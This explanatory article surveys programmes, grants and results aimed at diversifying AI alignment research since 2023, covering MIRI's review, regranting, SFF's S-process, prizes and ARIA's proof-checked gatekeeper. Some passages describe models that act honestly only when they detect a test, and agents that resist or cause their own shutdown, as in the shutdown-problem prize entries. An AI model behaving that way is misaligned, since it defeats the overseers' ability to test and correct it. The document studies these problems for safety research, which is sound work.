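# Efforts to diversify AI alignment research since 2023: programmes, grants and results

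## What does it mean to diversify alignment research, and why did funders try?

AI alignment research is work on making AI systems, including ones more capable than today's, pursue what their developers and users intend. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, describes the subject in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* (2026) as how to build and deploy AI that follows human intent, avoids harmful side effects and stays under human oversight. Most of this work now consists of experiments on existing models, mainly large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Since 2023, several governments, foundations and fellowship programmes have funded other kinds of research: mathematical theory, neglected approaches, and contributions from fields such as economics and cognitive science. Diversifying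 alignment research means spreading its money, people or output across more methods, funders or institutions.

### The kinds of alignment research

Prosaic alignment is alignment research that assumes advanced AI will resemble current machine learning and works mainly by experiment on existing models. It is called "prosaic" because it assumes developers can build very capable systems without a fundamentally new idea about intelligence. If that is right, researchers can try their techniques on the models they already have, as the explainer site AISafety.info notes in *What is prosaic alignment?*. One example the site gives is debate. Two copies of a model argue opposite sides of a question before a person who could not settle it alone, and researchers test whether that person reaches the right answer more often than after hearing a single model's advice. A small team can recruit judges, run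 the comparison and have a result within months.

Theoretical alignment research seeks definitions, proofs or general models of aligned or misaligned systems, whether or not it runs experiments. For example, UK AISI asks in its agenda for the Alignment Project, an international fund it launched in July 2025, which choices of training algorithm or network architecture most strongly tilt a model towards helpful rather than deceptive behaviour. The question is hard because many different settings of a network's weights fit the same training data equally well. One setting might give an honest model and another a model that behaves honestly only when it detects a test. If both had the same training scores, the developer could not use them to tell which model had emerged. The outcome depends on the training procedure's inductive bias, its tendency to land on some solutions rather than others. Theorists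 want a mathematical account that predicts this tendency before anyone trains the system.

Agent foundations is the theoretical study of goals, agency, optimisation and embedded reasoning, independent of any one AI architecture. The name comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US nonprofit, where Soares and Fallenstein (2014) set out a list of open problems in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. One of them, naturalized induction, starts from an idealised predictor that Ray Solomonoff described in 1964. The predictor receives one bit from its environment at each turn and must predict the next. It treats every computer program that could have generated the bits as a possible world, gives a program of length *n* bits a weight of 2<sup>−n</sup> so that simpler worlds count for more, and drops the programs that the data contradict. This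 settles what the possible worlds are, how plausible each is at the start and how to score the predictor, but it places the predictor outside the world it predicts. A real AI system runs on hardware inside that world. Soares and Fallenstein therefore asked which environments contain a given algorithm, what "simpler" means among them, and how to score an agent that is part of what it predicts, questions that experiments on chatbots seem unlikely to help answer.

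These categories overlap. The inductive-bias question is theoretical, yet it concerns the kind of network that companies train today. AISafety.info lists debate as a prosaic proposal. UK AISI, whose agenda runs roughly from the most theoretical areas to the most empirical, says that many of its alignment questions focus on debate and related ways of supervising strong systems. Its agenda also includes AI control, meaning measures that stop a system from doing harm even when it tries to. Agent foundations is the furthest from experiment, and a funder can support a lot of theory without funding any of it.

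### Three senses of "concentrated"

A field can be concentrated in three ways: most of the work uses a few techniques, most of the money comes from a few funders, or most of the work happens at a few institutions. People who complain about concentration often don't say which kind they mean, and this matters because one kind can increase while another decreases.

A hypothetical field spends £10 million a year, with £9 million going to experiments and £1 million to theory. Four funders give £2.5 million each, and ten universities receive £1 million each. A new foundation then starts giving another £10 million a year to a single new institute, all of it for theory.

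| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Total spending | £10m | £20m |
| Largest method's share | 90% (experiments) | 55% (theory) |
| Largest funder's share | 25% | 50% |
| Largest institution's share | 10% | 50% |

Alignment research has become much less concentrated by method and much more concentrated by funder and institution. This lowers the risk that every researcher is relying on the same technical approach, but raises the risk that one foundation's preferences could determine a subject's future. Whether the field is healthier depends on which risk one considers more serious.

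The result also depends on whether one counts money or people. The new institute may need two years to hire, and during that time the share of people doing theory would hardly change, even though theory's share of the money had. Theory's share of the money can also fall while its funding grows. If funding for theory rose from £1 million to £3 million while funding for experiments rose from £9 million to £57 million, theory's share would fall from 10% to 5%.

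### The field in 2022 and 2023

The programmes that followed were a response to a small, fast-changing field. *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (McAleese, 2022) put the number of full-time technical safety researchers in September 2022 at about 300, with another 100 people in non-technical work. The usual guess before then had been 100 in all. Output had grown faster than headcount. A reply in the paper's discussion thread cites a count of new preprints and posts on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for the field, that rose from fewer than 20 in 2017 to more than 400 in 2022. Forum posts accounted for most of the growth, so much of this literature had never appeared in a journal or at a conference.

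Language models gave the newcomers something to test. OpenAI trained ChatGPT on human ratings of its answers and released it in November 2022, and anyone with an internet connection could then look for ways such training failed. Meanwhile, companies built their own safety teams, which had access to unreleased models and more computing power than any university group. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a "Superalignment" team and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then.

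Theoretical research had nothing on that scale. In late 2023, roughly two people worked on Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda, which aims at a mathematical theory of agents that learn. Roughly two more worked on John Wentworth's natural abstractions agenda, which studies the hypothesis that very different minds come to form similar concepts. These headcounts are guesses, and they miss academics who did relevant mathematics without calling it alignment. Even so, a single resignation could end a line of research.

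### Why funders paid for other work

Funders most often say that they diversify because present methods may stop working as systems improve. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) argued this in the most detail. It was the founding thesis of a programme backed with £59 million by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), where David Dalrymple was then a programme director. It criticised the two standard safety checks, evaluations and red-teaming. In an evaluation, developers put a finite set of questions to a model and estimate how often it answers unsafely. In red-teaming, skilled users try to provoke the worst behaviour they can. Either check can reveal a problem, but neither gives much assurance when it finds none, because users will try prompts outside the test set and build the model into larger pieces of software that nobody tested.

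If a model gives no unsafe answer to 3,000 randomly drawn questions, its failure rate on questions of that kind is below about one in a thousand, with 95% confidence. At a hundred million questions a day, that still allows up to about 100,000 failures daily, and the bound no longer applies once users ask different kinds of questions. Dalrymple wanted a stronger statement: for every condition *C* in an infinite family *I* of plausible starting conditions, the probability of unsafe behaviour given *C* is at most *p*. This requires a proof, because no amount of sampling can establish a claim about every member of an infinite set.

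Soares and Fallenstein had given a related example, in which researchers set an evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a repeating signal. The algorithm turned the tracks on the circuit board into a makeshift radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. The design would have passed a test that checked only for a repeating signal. Andrea Lincoln, a computer scientist at Boston University whose endorsement appears on UK AISI's site for the Alignment Project, has said more generally that provable guarantees suit problems where the solution must withstand optimisation pressure, meaning a search that will find any gap the designer left.

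All this is a strong argument against relying on tests alone, but a weaker one for theory. A proof about how an AI system behaves in the world depends on a mathematical model of the world, so the guarantee is only as good as the model. Dalrymple proposed that AI systems would help to build the models and human experts would audit them. In 2024 his programme bet that this could be done even for something as messy as a hospital or a power grid. ARIA revised the thesis in May 2026.

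Funders have also pointed to gaps that companies leave. ARIA takes on only programmes that are unlikely to happen without it, and Dalrymple reported that very little research effort, even within AI safety, was going into quantitative guarantees. OpenAI wrote of ideas that may not fit any one organisation's roadmap in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, which explained its 2026 contribution to the Alignment Project. Prioritising neglected work is an old idea in the field. Soares and Fallenstein chose their problems partly for being "uncrowded", and they left out program verification, which they considered essential, because a lively community was already working on it. But an approach can also be neglected because researchers rightly judge that it won't work. Dalrymple acknowledged that quantitative guarantees attracted little effort because most researchers thought them impossible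 or impracticable.

Another reason to diversify was to bring in people and tools from outside the field. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* has eleven areas, including cryptography, computational complexity, economic theory, learning theory and cognitive science, and UK AISI arranged it by discipline so that specialists could go straight to their own questions. Some alignment problems resemble ones these disciplines already study. Complexity theorists have known for decades that a weak verifier can check certain claims by a far more powerful prover if the two follow the right protocol, and a person supervising a more capable AI system is in a similar position. Economists study how to design contracts for an agent who knows more than the employer. These analogies may not hold, since an economist's agent has stable preferences and a language model may not. But trying one out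 takes a few researcher-years, and the alternative is to wait for machine-learning researchers to reinvent the tools.

Governments have a commercial motive too. According to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, the British government described alignment as a way to remove one of the largest barriers to AI adoption. A funder with that motive will tend to favour work that people can use within a few years, and not all theory is useful that soon.

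### The case for staying with experiments

Experiments show researchers when they are wrong. A researcher who thinks a training technique makes a model more honest can apply it, measure the change and, if it fails, drop the idea within a month. Researchers who prove theorems about systems that nobody has built don't get this correction, and a small community with its own vocabulary can pursue a mistaken idea for a long time. OpenAI makes the same argument for releasing systems gradually, saying that deployment gives concrete evidence of what works.

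Short timelines strengthen this argument. If very capable AI arrives within a few years, its builders will probably have used methods close to today's, so findings about present models should carry over. Theory that needs a decade would come too late. Dalrymple hoped for a route to safe AI that took less than 15 years, and he recorded the objection that quantitative guarantees would take too long and offer too little value compared with using frontier models directly. Even if advanced AI needs new ideas, it will probably share some techniques with today's systems, so experiments on these systems would keep part of their value.

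Soares and Fallenstein conceded part of this. They wrote that engineering has often run ahead of theory, and they argued for putting theory first only where mistakes can cost lives. They used chess as their example. In 1950 Claude Shannon described ideal play as a search through a tree of possible moves, and without that description it would be hard to justify confidence in any practical shortcut. Much depends on whether the first serious failure of an advanced AI system leaves room for a second attempt. If it does, engineers can learn about AI as they learned about bridges and aircraft, partly from failures.

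A newer reply draws the opposite conclusion from short timelines. The nonprofit Resolution argues in *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* (2026) that frontier AI systems can now make non-trivial progress on theory, and that theory offers them more sources of ground truth than raising a score on an experimental metric does. A program can check a proof, so an AI assistant can make thousands of attempts without a person marking each one. This could shorten the decade that theory was supposed to need, but it works best where the definitions already exist. A proof checker can confirm that a theorem follows from its premises, but it can't check whether the premises capture honesty or harm. Naturalized induction and many of the other problems on Soares and Fallenstein's list still lack adequate definitions.

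Much of the disagreement is about how likely alternative approaches are to work and whether they would fail for the same reasons as mainstream methods, neither of which anyone can measure well. As an invented example, suppose mainstream methods have a 50% chance of success and another £10 million would raise it to 51%. Suppose the same money would give some theoretical approach a 4% chance of working, independently of the mainstream. The theoretical approach matters only in the half of cases where the mainstream fails, so funding it would add 2 percentage points to the overall chance of success, twice as much as funding the mainstream. If its chance of working were only 1%, it would add half a point, and the money should go to mainstream methods. If it would fail for the same reasons as the mainstream, it would add nothing, however much funders spent. Diversifying therefore makes sense only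 if the alternatives have some real chance of working and would fail for different reasons, and funding many disciplines doesn't show that either is true.

### What counts as a deliberate effort

A programme counts as a deliberate effort to diversify if its funder has said it aims to fund theory, neglected approaches or people from other disciplines. The Alignment Project is the clearest example. In *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, UK AISI says that it wants to "expand the scale and diversity of ideas and approaches" and that it chose its research areas because the AI safety community underrates them. Much smaller schemes also qualify. In *AI alignment topics*, an undated funding note, Christiano expected his money to go to topics outside the usual paradigms of machine learning or to researchers with unusual backgrounds, though he would not reject a project for being too traditional.

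By this test, the growth of safety teams inside companies does not count, however varied their work. Neither a general university grant that a theorist happens to win nor hiring a mathematician to run experiments on language models counts either. A stated aim is a low bar, since a funder can say it wants unusual ideas and then pay for the usual ones. The aim can be checked against the grants the funder made.

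Some calls for proposals only partly count as efforts to diversify the field. In 2025 Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety (renamed Coefficient Giving later that year), invited proposals in a long list of mostly experimental areas. The list also included, near its end, the theoretical study of inductive biases, "trust from first principles" and new moonshots for aligning superintelligence. Only those items make this otherwise general call part of the effort to diversify.

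## Why is speculative alignment theory hard to fund, and which grant designs have been tried?

Even a funder that has decided to pay for speculative alignment theory has little evidence to help it choose among applicants. The field has no benchmark, and its results take years. Many applicants have no academic record, and most of the people qualified to judge the applications know the applicants.

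### Why the work is hard to judge

Experimenters often compare techniques on a shared test, so a funder without much expertise can see whether a score went up. A funder learns less from a correct proof, because the proof doesn't show whether the theorem matters for AI systems. Maximilian Snyder's winning entry in AI Alignment Awards (2023), a prize contest, is an example. It concerned the shutdown problem, which is how to design an AI system that pursues its goals competently but neither resists nor tries to cause its own shutdown. Snyder took two conditions that seem reasonable for such a system. First, if two actions carry the same probability of shutdown, the system should prefer the one with the higher expected value for its goals. Second, if one action has the higher expected value both when shutdown happens and when it doesn't, the system should prefer that action, whatever the two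 probabilities of shutdown. Otherwise it would be giving up value to influence whether it gets switched off.

Snyder proved that no system can always satisfy both conditions without circular preferences. Four actions with invented values show how this happens:

| Action | Probability of shutdown | Value if shut down | Value if not | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| B | 90% | 1 | 11 | 2 |
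| C | 10% | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| D | 10% | 11 | 1 | 2 |

Under the first condition, the system prefers A to B and C to D, because the probabilities match within each pair and 9 is more than 2. Under the second, it prefers B to C and D to A, because B is better than C whether or not shutdown happens, and so is D compared with A. These preferences form a cycle, with A preferred to B, B to C, C to D, and D to A.

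Checking the entry takes a few minutes, but working out its value takes much longer. Nate Soares, who judged it, expected it to help people analyse proposed solutions, since each proposal has to give up at least one of its conditions. Whether that brings anyone closer to a system that accepts shutdown depends on later work, which a funder can't see in advance. Small grants to individuals often cover six months or a year, so funders usually have to decide on renewal before they know whether the work has helped.

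Qualified reviewers are scarce because the field is small. So few people worked on Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda in 2023 that almost anyone who could assess a proposal on it would have known the applicant. Outside mathematicians can check the proofs, but few have a view on which questions matter for AI.

When funders can't judge a proposal, they tend to fall back on the applicant's publications, doctorate or university post. These are also poor guides in alignment theory, because many theorists publish on internet forums and some well-known ones have no doctorate. John Wentworth, who works on natural abstractions, has only an undergraduate degree.

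### Open Philanthropy's review of MIRI

In 2016 Open Philanthropy tried to overcome these difficulties by spending a lot of effort on one applicant, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose main research was agent foundations. At Open Philanthropy's request, MIRI sent five results from the previous 18 months that it considered noteworthy. Four were about logical uncertainty, the problem of giving sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too much computation to settle. The other was about reflective reasoning, or how a computer system can reason reliably about computations like its own.

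Open Philanthropy's four technical advisors were Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. Two of them reviewed each of the four results MIRI had written up. Open Philanthropy also commissioned outside reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Daniel Dewey, a programme officer, spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda, and staff and advisors then met for a day to compare impressions.

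Even so, Open Philanthropy found only one outside reviewer for the paper on reflective reasoning, because so few people had the right background. It asked for work by newer staff partly because Christiano might have collaborated with MIRI on older papers. Outside reviewers did not assess a result on "logical induction" because MIRI hadn't written it up and wanted it kept confidential at the time.

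The reviewers thought the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", apart from the paper on reflective reasoning. That paper's outside reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have done the work. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what a bright graduate student without a supervisor might produce in one to three years. Its advisors also doubted that the agenda was relevant, and largely agreed that it was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years.

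MIRI had predicted this reception, telling Open Philanthropy that reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for, whether or not MIRI had made substantial progress. If MIRI was right, the reviews contained almost no information about its progress. But an organisation that had made no progress would have the same reason to make this prediction, and Open Philanthropy saw no compelling alternative to the reviews.

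Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 for one year, having decided against $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers. It acknowledged that it could have justified any figure between zero and $1.5 million a year. Most of its reasons for giving anything had little to do with the five results. For example, it thought it might have misjudged the research and that MIRI was unlikely to get much money from traditional sources. It also valued intellectual diversity, because MIRI's staff thought hard about how standard approaches could go wrong. MIRI (2016) announced the award as its largest grant to date.

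In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years (*Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*). That is $1.25 million a year, close to the sum it had turned down in 2016. In 2019 it added $2,652,500 over two years, this time with a committee as the grant investigator (*Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)*).

Few funders could afford such a review for every applicant. At an assumed $100 an hour, Dewey's 100 hours alone would cost $10,000, which is 2% of a $500,000 grant but 40% of a $25,000 one.

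### Wentworth's argument about easy problems

In *The Field of AI Alignment* (December 2024), John Wentworth argued that the difficulty of judging hard research has distorted the whole field. He compared alignment researchers to the drunk man in an old joke, who lost his keys in the park but searches under a streetlight because he can see there.

Wentworth imagined two new researchers on short grants. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows even when the sensors people rely on have been tampered with. After a few months she understands why the problem is hard, sees that she is making no progress and changes subject. Bob works on debate, produces some small but tangible results and feels that he is making progress. Funders renew his grant because they can see his output, though nobody can easily measure whether his work makes advanced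 AI safer. If this happens across a field, most researchers end up working on tractable problems, whether or not those problems are important.

Wentworth also offered a psychological explanation. A newcomer who reaches the core of a hard problem often sees no way to start, turns to an easier version and justifies the switch afterwards. He thought people with roughly the ability and technical knowledge of a postdoctoral physicist were much less prone to this, because they can see where to begin. He blamed recruitment through effective altruism clubs at universities, which mostly bring in undergraduates. He wanted the field to recruit physicists instead and let them form a largely separate community. He pointed to ILIAD, a conference on alignment theory, as a small example.

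One reviewer on the forum LessWrong thought much of what Wentworth criticised was "correct prioritization by tractability", and added that the field, including agent foundations, was growing every year. The reviewer also disputed his account of the technical background of researchers in MATS, a training programme, and cited Leo Gao's reply that most work in many fields is poor, often predictably so, but a few people do good work anyway. A more sympathetic reviewer found his description of flinching from hard problems insightful, but thought researchers with good taste could do great work by following their curiosity, without trying to solve the whole problem. Another reply to *The Field of AI Alignment* argued that theory was neglected because many people concluded, after MIRI in effect declared defeat, that any approach like agent foundations was doomed.

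Wentworth conceded that the easy problems might also be the right ones. His model implies that funders would drift towards them either way, so the drift isn't evidence that they have chosen badly. It also doesn't imply that they should simply pay for harder problems, since Alice was right to stop and another year's salary would probably have produced nothing. Funders need to find the people who would make progress where she couldn't, so they still have to judge researchers.

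### Regranting

Government programmes handle this uncertainty in their own ways. For example, ARIA can stop a call midway, and the Alignment Project uses research sponsors to help write applications. Private funders have mostly experimented with who makes funding decisions and when.

In regranting, a funder gives chosen individuals a budget to make grants on their own judgement. Manifund (2026), a charitable funding platform, has run a regranting programme for AI safety every year since 2023. In 2025, 13 regrantors gave away $2 million. For 2026 Manifund proposed 10 to 15 regrantors starting with $100,000 each, or a larger programme if it could raise $5 million. It argued that many people's first $100,000 of grants will be better than a professional grantmaker's last $100,000, because each person knows of a few good opportunities that others have missed.

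This helps most with applicants who lack credentials. A regrantor who has watched someone work for a year can decide quickly without a publication list. But regrantors are close to applicants, the same problem that makes expert reviewers hard to find. They may favour friends, and may never hear of people outside their networks. Manifund gives larger budgets to regrantors who make good grants, so it still needs a way to tell which grants were good.

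Manifund highlighted six successful grants in 2026, including ones for interpretability software, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge and a newsletter about China. Only one of the six went to an organisation known for theory, Timaeus, which received $143,000 in August 2023 and studies how structure forms inside neural networks during training.

### Testing Manifund's 53-fold return

In a separate post, Manifund (2026) calculated what the $143,000 Timaeus grant would have earned if Timaeus had been a start-up. Timaeus raised $599,700 in 2023. In 2026 it merged into Resolution, which received $160 million from Coefficient Giving. Manifund credited Timaeus with 20% of that, or $32 million, which is about 53 times what Timaeus raised in 2023. At that multiple, the grant would have been worth about $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million that Manifund's regranting had cost to date.

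The 20% is a guess. Manifund thought about half of Resolution's founding team came from Timaeus, but chose a lower share because Geoffrey Irving, who came from UK AISI, may deserve much of the credit. The calculation also leaves out dilution, which shrinks earlier investors' stakes when a company sells new shares. Timaeus raised more money in 2024 and 2025, and Resolution's grant followed in 2026. The last column of the table assumes that each of those years' funding bought a fifth of the organisation, which multiplies the 2023 stake by 0.8 three times.

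| Share of the $160m credited to Timaeus | Multiple | Value of the $143,000 | Value after dilution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27 | $3.8m | $2.0m |
| 20% | 53 | $7.6m | $3.9m |
| 50% | 133 | $19.1m | $9.8m |

The grant covers the $5.2 million only if Timaeus deserves at least 14% of the credit, assuming no dilution. Even Manifund's own 20% isn't enough with dilution at this rate.

The larger problem, which better estimates wouldn't fix, is that the return measures later fundraising. An investor's gain is at least loosely tied to a company's likely profits. Here the gain is one large donation, which shows that Coefficient Giving thought well of Resolution's plans in 2026, but not that Timaeus's research had made any AI system safer.

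Manifund also chose this case after it knew the outcome, and any funder that makes enough small grants can expect to have backed one organisation that later became large. Manifund may be right that a few successes can justify the whole programme because most of the value in giving comes from rare hits. But a fairer test would set the measure of success in advance and apply it to every grant.

The calculation also does not show that regrantors choose better than other funders. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) gave Timaeus $455,000 later in 2023 through a different process, and by the same arithmetic that grant grew to about $24 million. Speed is the stronger argument for regranting. Jesse Hoogland, who founded Timaeus, said that Manifund's early support let the team start months sooner.

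### The S-process and speculation grants

SFF, whose main funder is Jaan Tallinn, divides its money using the S-process. Each evaluator draws a curve for each applicant showing how much they value each additional dollar. The software then lets the evaluators take turns giving money to the applicant for whom they value the next dollar most. That value usually falls as an applicant receives money, so the evaluators move on to others.

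The S-process suits theory because an applicant doesn't need general agreement. Suppose six evaluators control equal shares of a round, and one ranks a theorist first while the other five see no value in the work. A panel that averaged scores would probably reject the theorist. Under the S-process, money from the enthusiast's share goes to the theorist first. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI and has served as an SFF evaluator four times, wrote in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* that he continued to value agent foundations and other unconventional technical work.

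The weakness of SFF's process is how little time evaluators have. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026), Mowshowitz reported that SFF's 2026 round had more than 200 applications even after an initial filter, and that evaluators were expected to spend about 30 hours. Divided equally, that is about nine minutes per application, compared with the 100 hours Dewey spent on MIRI alone. Mowshowitz spent more time than expected, still felt he had far too little, and thought the process was "clearly breaking down". The year before, he had written that evaluators inevitably relied on heuristics. This is likely to disadvantage unfamiliar theory, which takes the longest to understand.

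SFF also uses speculation grants, in which it gives individuals budgets for quick grants and reimburses those budgets if the main round later funds the same projects. This addresses what Manifund calls "funder chicken", in which each funder waits for someone else to pay so that it can save its own money. Reimbursement gives speculators less reason to avoid projects that a larger funder would support anyway.

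But the speculator gets the money back only if later evaluators like the project. Speculators who want to keep making grants therefore have a reason to fund what they expect evaluators to like, which may work against theory that the evaluators don't understand. SFF has also normally expected applicants to have a speculation grant before it considers them on equal terms in the main round, although evaluators can make exceptions. This puts theorists whom no speculator knows at a disadvantage.

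### Lightcone Commons

Oliver Habryka, head of the nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure, launched Lightcone Commons in 2026 to open a version of the S-process to more funders, with the aim of running a round every three months. Evaluators rank the applicants they would fund, and funders can support applicants directly or allocate money according to an evaluator's ranking. Funders who want the same project split the cost in proportion to their budgets. If a funder with $3 million wants a theorist to receive up to $100,000 and one with $1 million wants the theorist to receive up to $150,000, they split the first $100,000 three to one. The smaller funder then pays the remaining $50,000 alone, so each pays $75,000.

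Habryka dropped the requirement for a speculation grant and let evaluators ignore applications outside their expertise. That should save them some time, though he still expects them to spend at least 40 to 50 hours when they start and 20 to 30 more each round. He kept a version of speculation grants in which a selected individual can fund an applicant immediately and recover the money if the next round supports the project.

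Lightcone Commons' confirmed evaluators include Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, and Nate Soares, its president. In 2016 Open Philanthropy struggled to find independent people who could judge MIRI's research. On Lightcone Commons, funders who trust MIRI's leaders can follow their recommendations, and others can ignore them. But funders now have to choose among evaluators, and a wealthy donor who can't assess theory may not be able to assess theorists' judgement either. Habryka suggests that funders who don't already trust an evaluator spend about ten hours on the evaluators' writing and debates. Evaluators receive 2% of the money they direct, which gives them a reason to make recommendations that funders find easy to follow.

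Habryka expected the first round to distribute $15 million to $25 million. Tentative commitments total about $24 million. Tallinn would give $10 million if others give as much, and Dustin Moskovitz, much of whose giving goes through Coefficient Giving, would give about $5 million. These two donors would provide about 60% of the money, so the platform diversifies who makes decisions more than who provides the funding. Applications closed on 23 August 2026, and Habryka plans to announce the recommendations by about 23 October.

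### Small grants to individuals

Another response is to make each grant so small that a mistake wastes little money. The Long-Term Future Fund, which now focuses almost entirely on AI, makes many such grants. In *Launching Lightspeed Grants*, Habryka listed grants by this fund and SFF that he considered especially good, including $23,544 for 12 episodes of a podcast about alignment research and $82,000 for a year of Robert Miles's videos. These grants paid for explanation, but similar sums can pay for research. In July 2023 two Manifund regrantors gave Joseph Bloom, an independent researcher, $25,000 for six months of work on interpretability. He now leads UK AISI's work on model transparency.

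Small grants help people without academic records, because the funder can pay for a few months and see what they produce. A few months of theory may produce little to show, though, and Wentworth's Alice would have nothing to put in a renewal application. Mowshowitz argues that having to keep justifying themselves to funders also pushes researchers toward work that others can easily judge. He recommends unconditional grants to people who have already done good work, but these don't help newcomers.

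Reviewing also takes a lot of work relative to the size of the grants. Astral Codex Ten, a blog that runs a general grants programme with only a few AI projects, received 654 applications in 2025 and funded 42. *ACX Grants Results 2025* reports that some good ideas went unfunded because the reviewers couldn't evaluate them in enough depth.

### Prizes

With a prize, the funder judges finished work and doesn't have to predict who will succeed. Entrants need no credentials, and the funder can keep its money if nothing good arrives. Christiano funded an early example, the AI Alignment Prize. *AI alignment prize winners and next round* reports that the first round drew more than 40 entries in two months and awarded $15,000 to six winners. Slepnev's *Announcement* reports 10 entries and $20,000 in prizes for the fourth round, which closed at the end of 2018. One of that round's two first prizes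 went to Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, who had both written papers for MIRI, for their series on embedded agency. That prize rewarded good theory that MIRI was probably already paying for.

At its launch, AI Alignment Awards offered up to $100,000 across two contests. One was about the shutdown problem and had $75,000 in support from Open Philanthropy. The other was about goal misgeneralisation, in which an AI system stays capable in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. *Winners of AI Alignment Awards Research Contest* (Akash, 13 July 2023) reports that the organisers received 118 submissions and gave seven final prizes worth $61,000 in total, plus five honourable mentions of $1,000 each.

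Elliott Thornley won the largest prize, $16,000. He proved that, under certain conditions, more useful agents try to prevent or cause their own shutdown in more situations. He then proposed training agents to have no preference between outcomes with different shutdown times. Snyder won $11,000 for his impossibility proof.

The judges' comments suggest that they were partly looking for promising people. Thane Ruthenis won $11,000 for a mathematical framework for goal misgeneralisation. Wentworth, who judged the entry, didn't think the proposal itself was particularly promising, but he praised Ruthenis's unusual grasp of one part of the problem. Another $6,000 went to an experimental paper on using language models to write tests for other models. Ethan Perez, one of its four authors, had advised the contest, so the organisers divided the money among the other three.

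Vanessa Kosoy's prize for her learning-theoretic agenda had a much narrower target. In September 2022 ALTER, an Israeli organisation, offered $50,000 for the best substantial contribution submitted before 1 October 2023. An entry needed either a new theorem that was hard to prove or an unexpected definition with many natural mathematical properties. ALTER barred its own staff, its board and the judges' close relatives from entering. Kosoy announced in *Prize and fast track to alignment research at ALTER* that the judges would be Adam Shimi, Alexander Appel, Daniel Filan and herself, so she would help decide what counted as progress on her own agenda. Each judge would give a finalist up to four points, and a winner needed at least 12 out of 16.

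ALTER received one submission and judged it insufficient, so it paid nothing. Kosoy had mainly hoped to find people to hire who could work with little guidance. The agenda relies on infra-Bayesianism, a difficult extension of probability theory for agents whose hypotheses don't include an exact description of the world. A prize could attract such people if they already knew the theory, but it offered no income to anyone who needed months to learn it, which was a serious obstacle. *Result of the bounty contest to explain infra-Bayes* describes a smaller contest in which the sponsor and other donors offered $1,480 for an explanation of the theory in the language of game theory. No entry did exactly that, but the sponsor paid 75% of the money to David Matolcsi for a non-technical introduction.

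## What did ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme fund, and why did it change course?

Private funders struggle to find reviewers who can judge unusual theory. ARIA used a simpler arrangement for Safeguarded AI. It tells applicants that the programme director chooses projects after hearing from expert reviewers, then justifies the choices inside the agency. The director, David Dalrymple, already thought mathematical guarantees for AI were worth pursuing, so theorists who applied didn't have to persuade a sceptical panel. But their funding depended on one person's plan, much of which ARIA rewrote between November 2025 and May 2026.

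### The gatekeeper procedure

Dalrymple wanted people to be able to use very capable AI systems without trusting them. His answer was a "gatekeeper", a safeguard that lets an AI system act only if a proof shows that the risk is low enough. In the versions that Dalrymple and later ARIA set out, the procedure has four steps:

1. Human experts, helped by AI assistants, write a mathematical model of the part of the world that matters for the task. The model defines the states the system can be in and how it moves between them.
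2. They write a safety specification, which is a precise limit on what may happen in that model. It usually caps the probability of some harm.
3. A powerful AI system, confined to a secure facility, proposes a plan or a controller together with a proof that it meets the specification.
4. A small program checks the proof. If the proof holds, the controller can act. If it fails, a more cautious backup controller takes over.

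Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, so the checking program can be simple enough for people to verify. The AI system that wrote the proof doesn't have to be honest, because a false proof fails the check. People still have to trust the model, the specification and the checker.

The model has to cover the AI system's surroundings as well as the system itself. Engineers need only an image classifier's inputs and outputs to specify that small changes to a picture must not change its label, but they need a model of the grid to specify that a town must not lose its electricity.

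### A worked example on a power grid

Suppose a town gets its electricity through one line that can safely carry 100 megawatts (MW). An AI controller can draw on a battery in the town to reduce the load on the line. The forecast for the next hour is 95 MW. The numbers are invented.

The engineers model actual demand as the forecast plus an error. They assume only that the error averages zero and has a standard deviation, a measure of its typical size, of at most 2 MW. Their specification requires the chance of overloading the line during the hour to be at most 1%.

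Cantelli's inequality bounds the chance of overload whatever the shape of the error's distribution. If the error's standard deviation is *s* and the margin between the expected flow and the limit is *m*, the chance of overload is at most *s*² / (*s*² + *m*²). The controller first proposes taking 10 MW from the battery. This leaves an expected flow of 85 MW and a margin of 15 MW, so the bound is 4 / (4 + 225), or 1.7%, and the checker rejects the plan. The controller then proposes 15 MW. The margin rises to 20 MW, the bound falls to 4 / (4 + 400), or 0.99%, and the checker accepts.

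The engineers could have made a stronger assumption, that errors follow a bell curve. The last two columns compare the results.

| Battery output | Margin | Highest possible chance of overload, any distribution | Chance of overload, bell curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 MW | 5 MW | 13.8% | 0.6% |
| 10 MW | 15 MW | 1.7% | Almost zero |
| 15 MW | 20 MW | 0.99% | Almost zero |

Under the bell-curve assumption, the controller can leave the battery alone and still meet the specification. If the assumption is wrong, the same decision could carry a risk of up to 13.8%, even though the proof would contain no mistake. The cautious model avoids this, but it drains 15 MW from the battery when that probably isn't needed.

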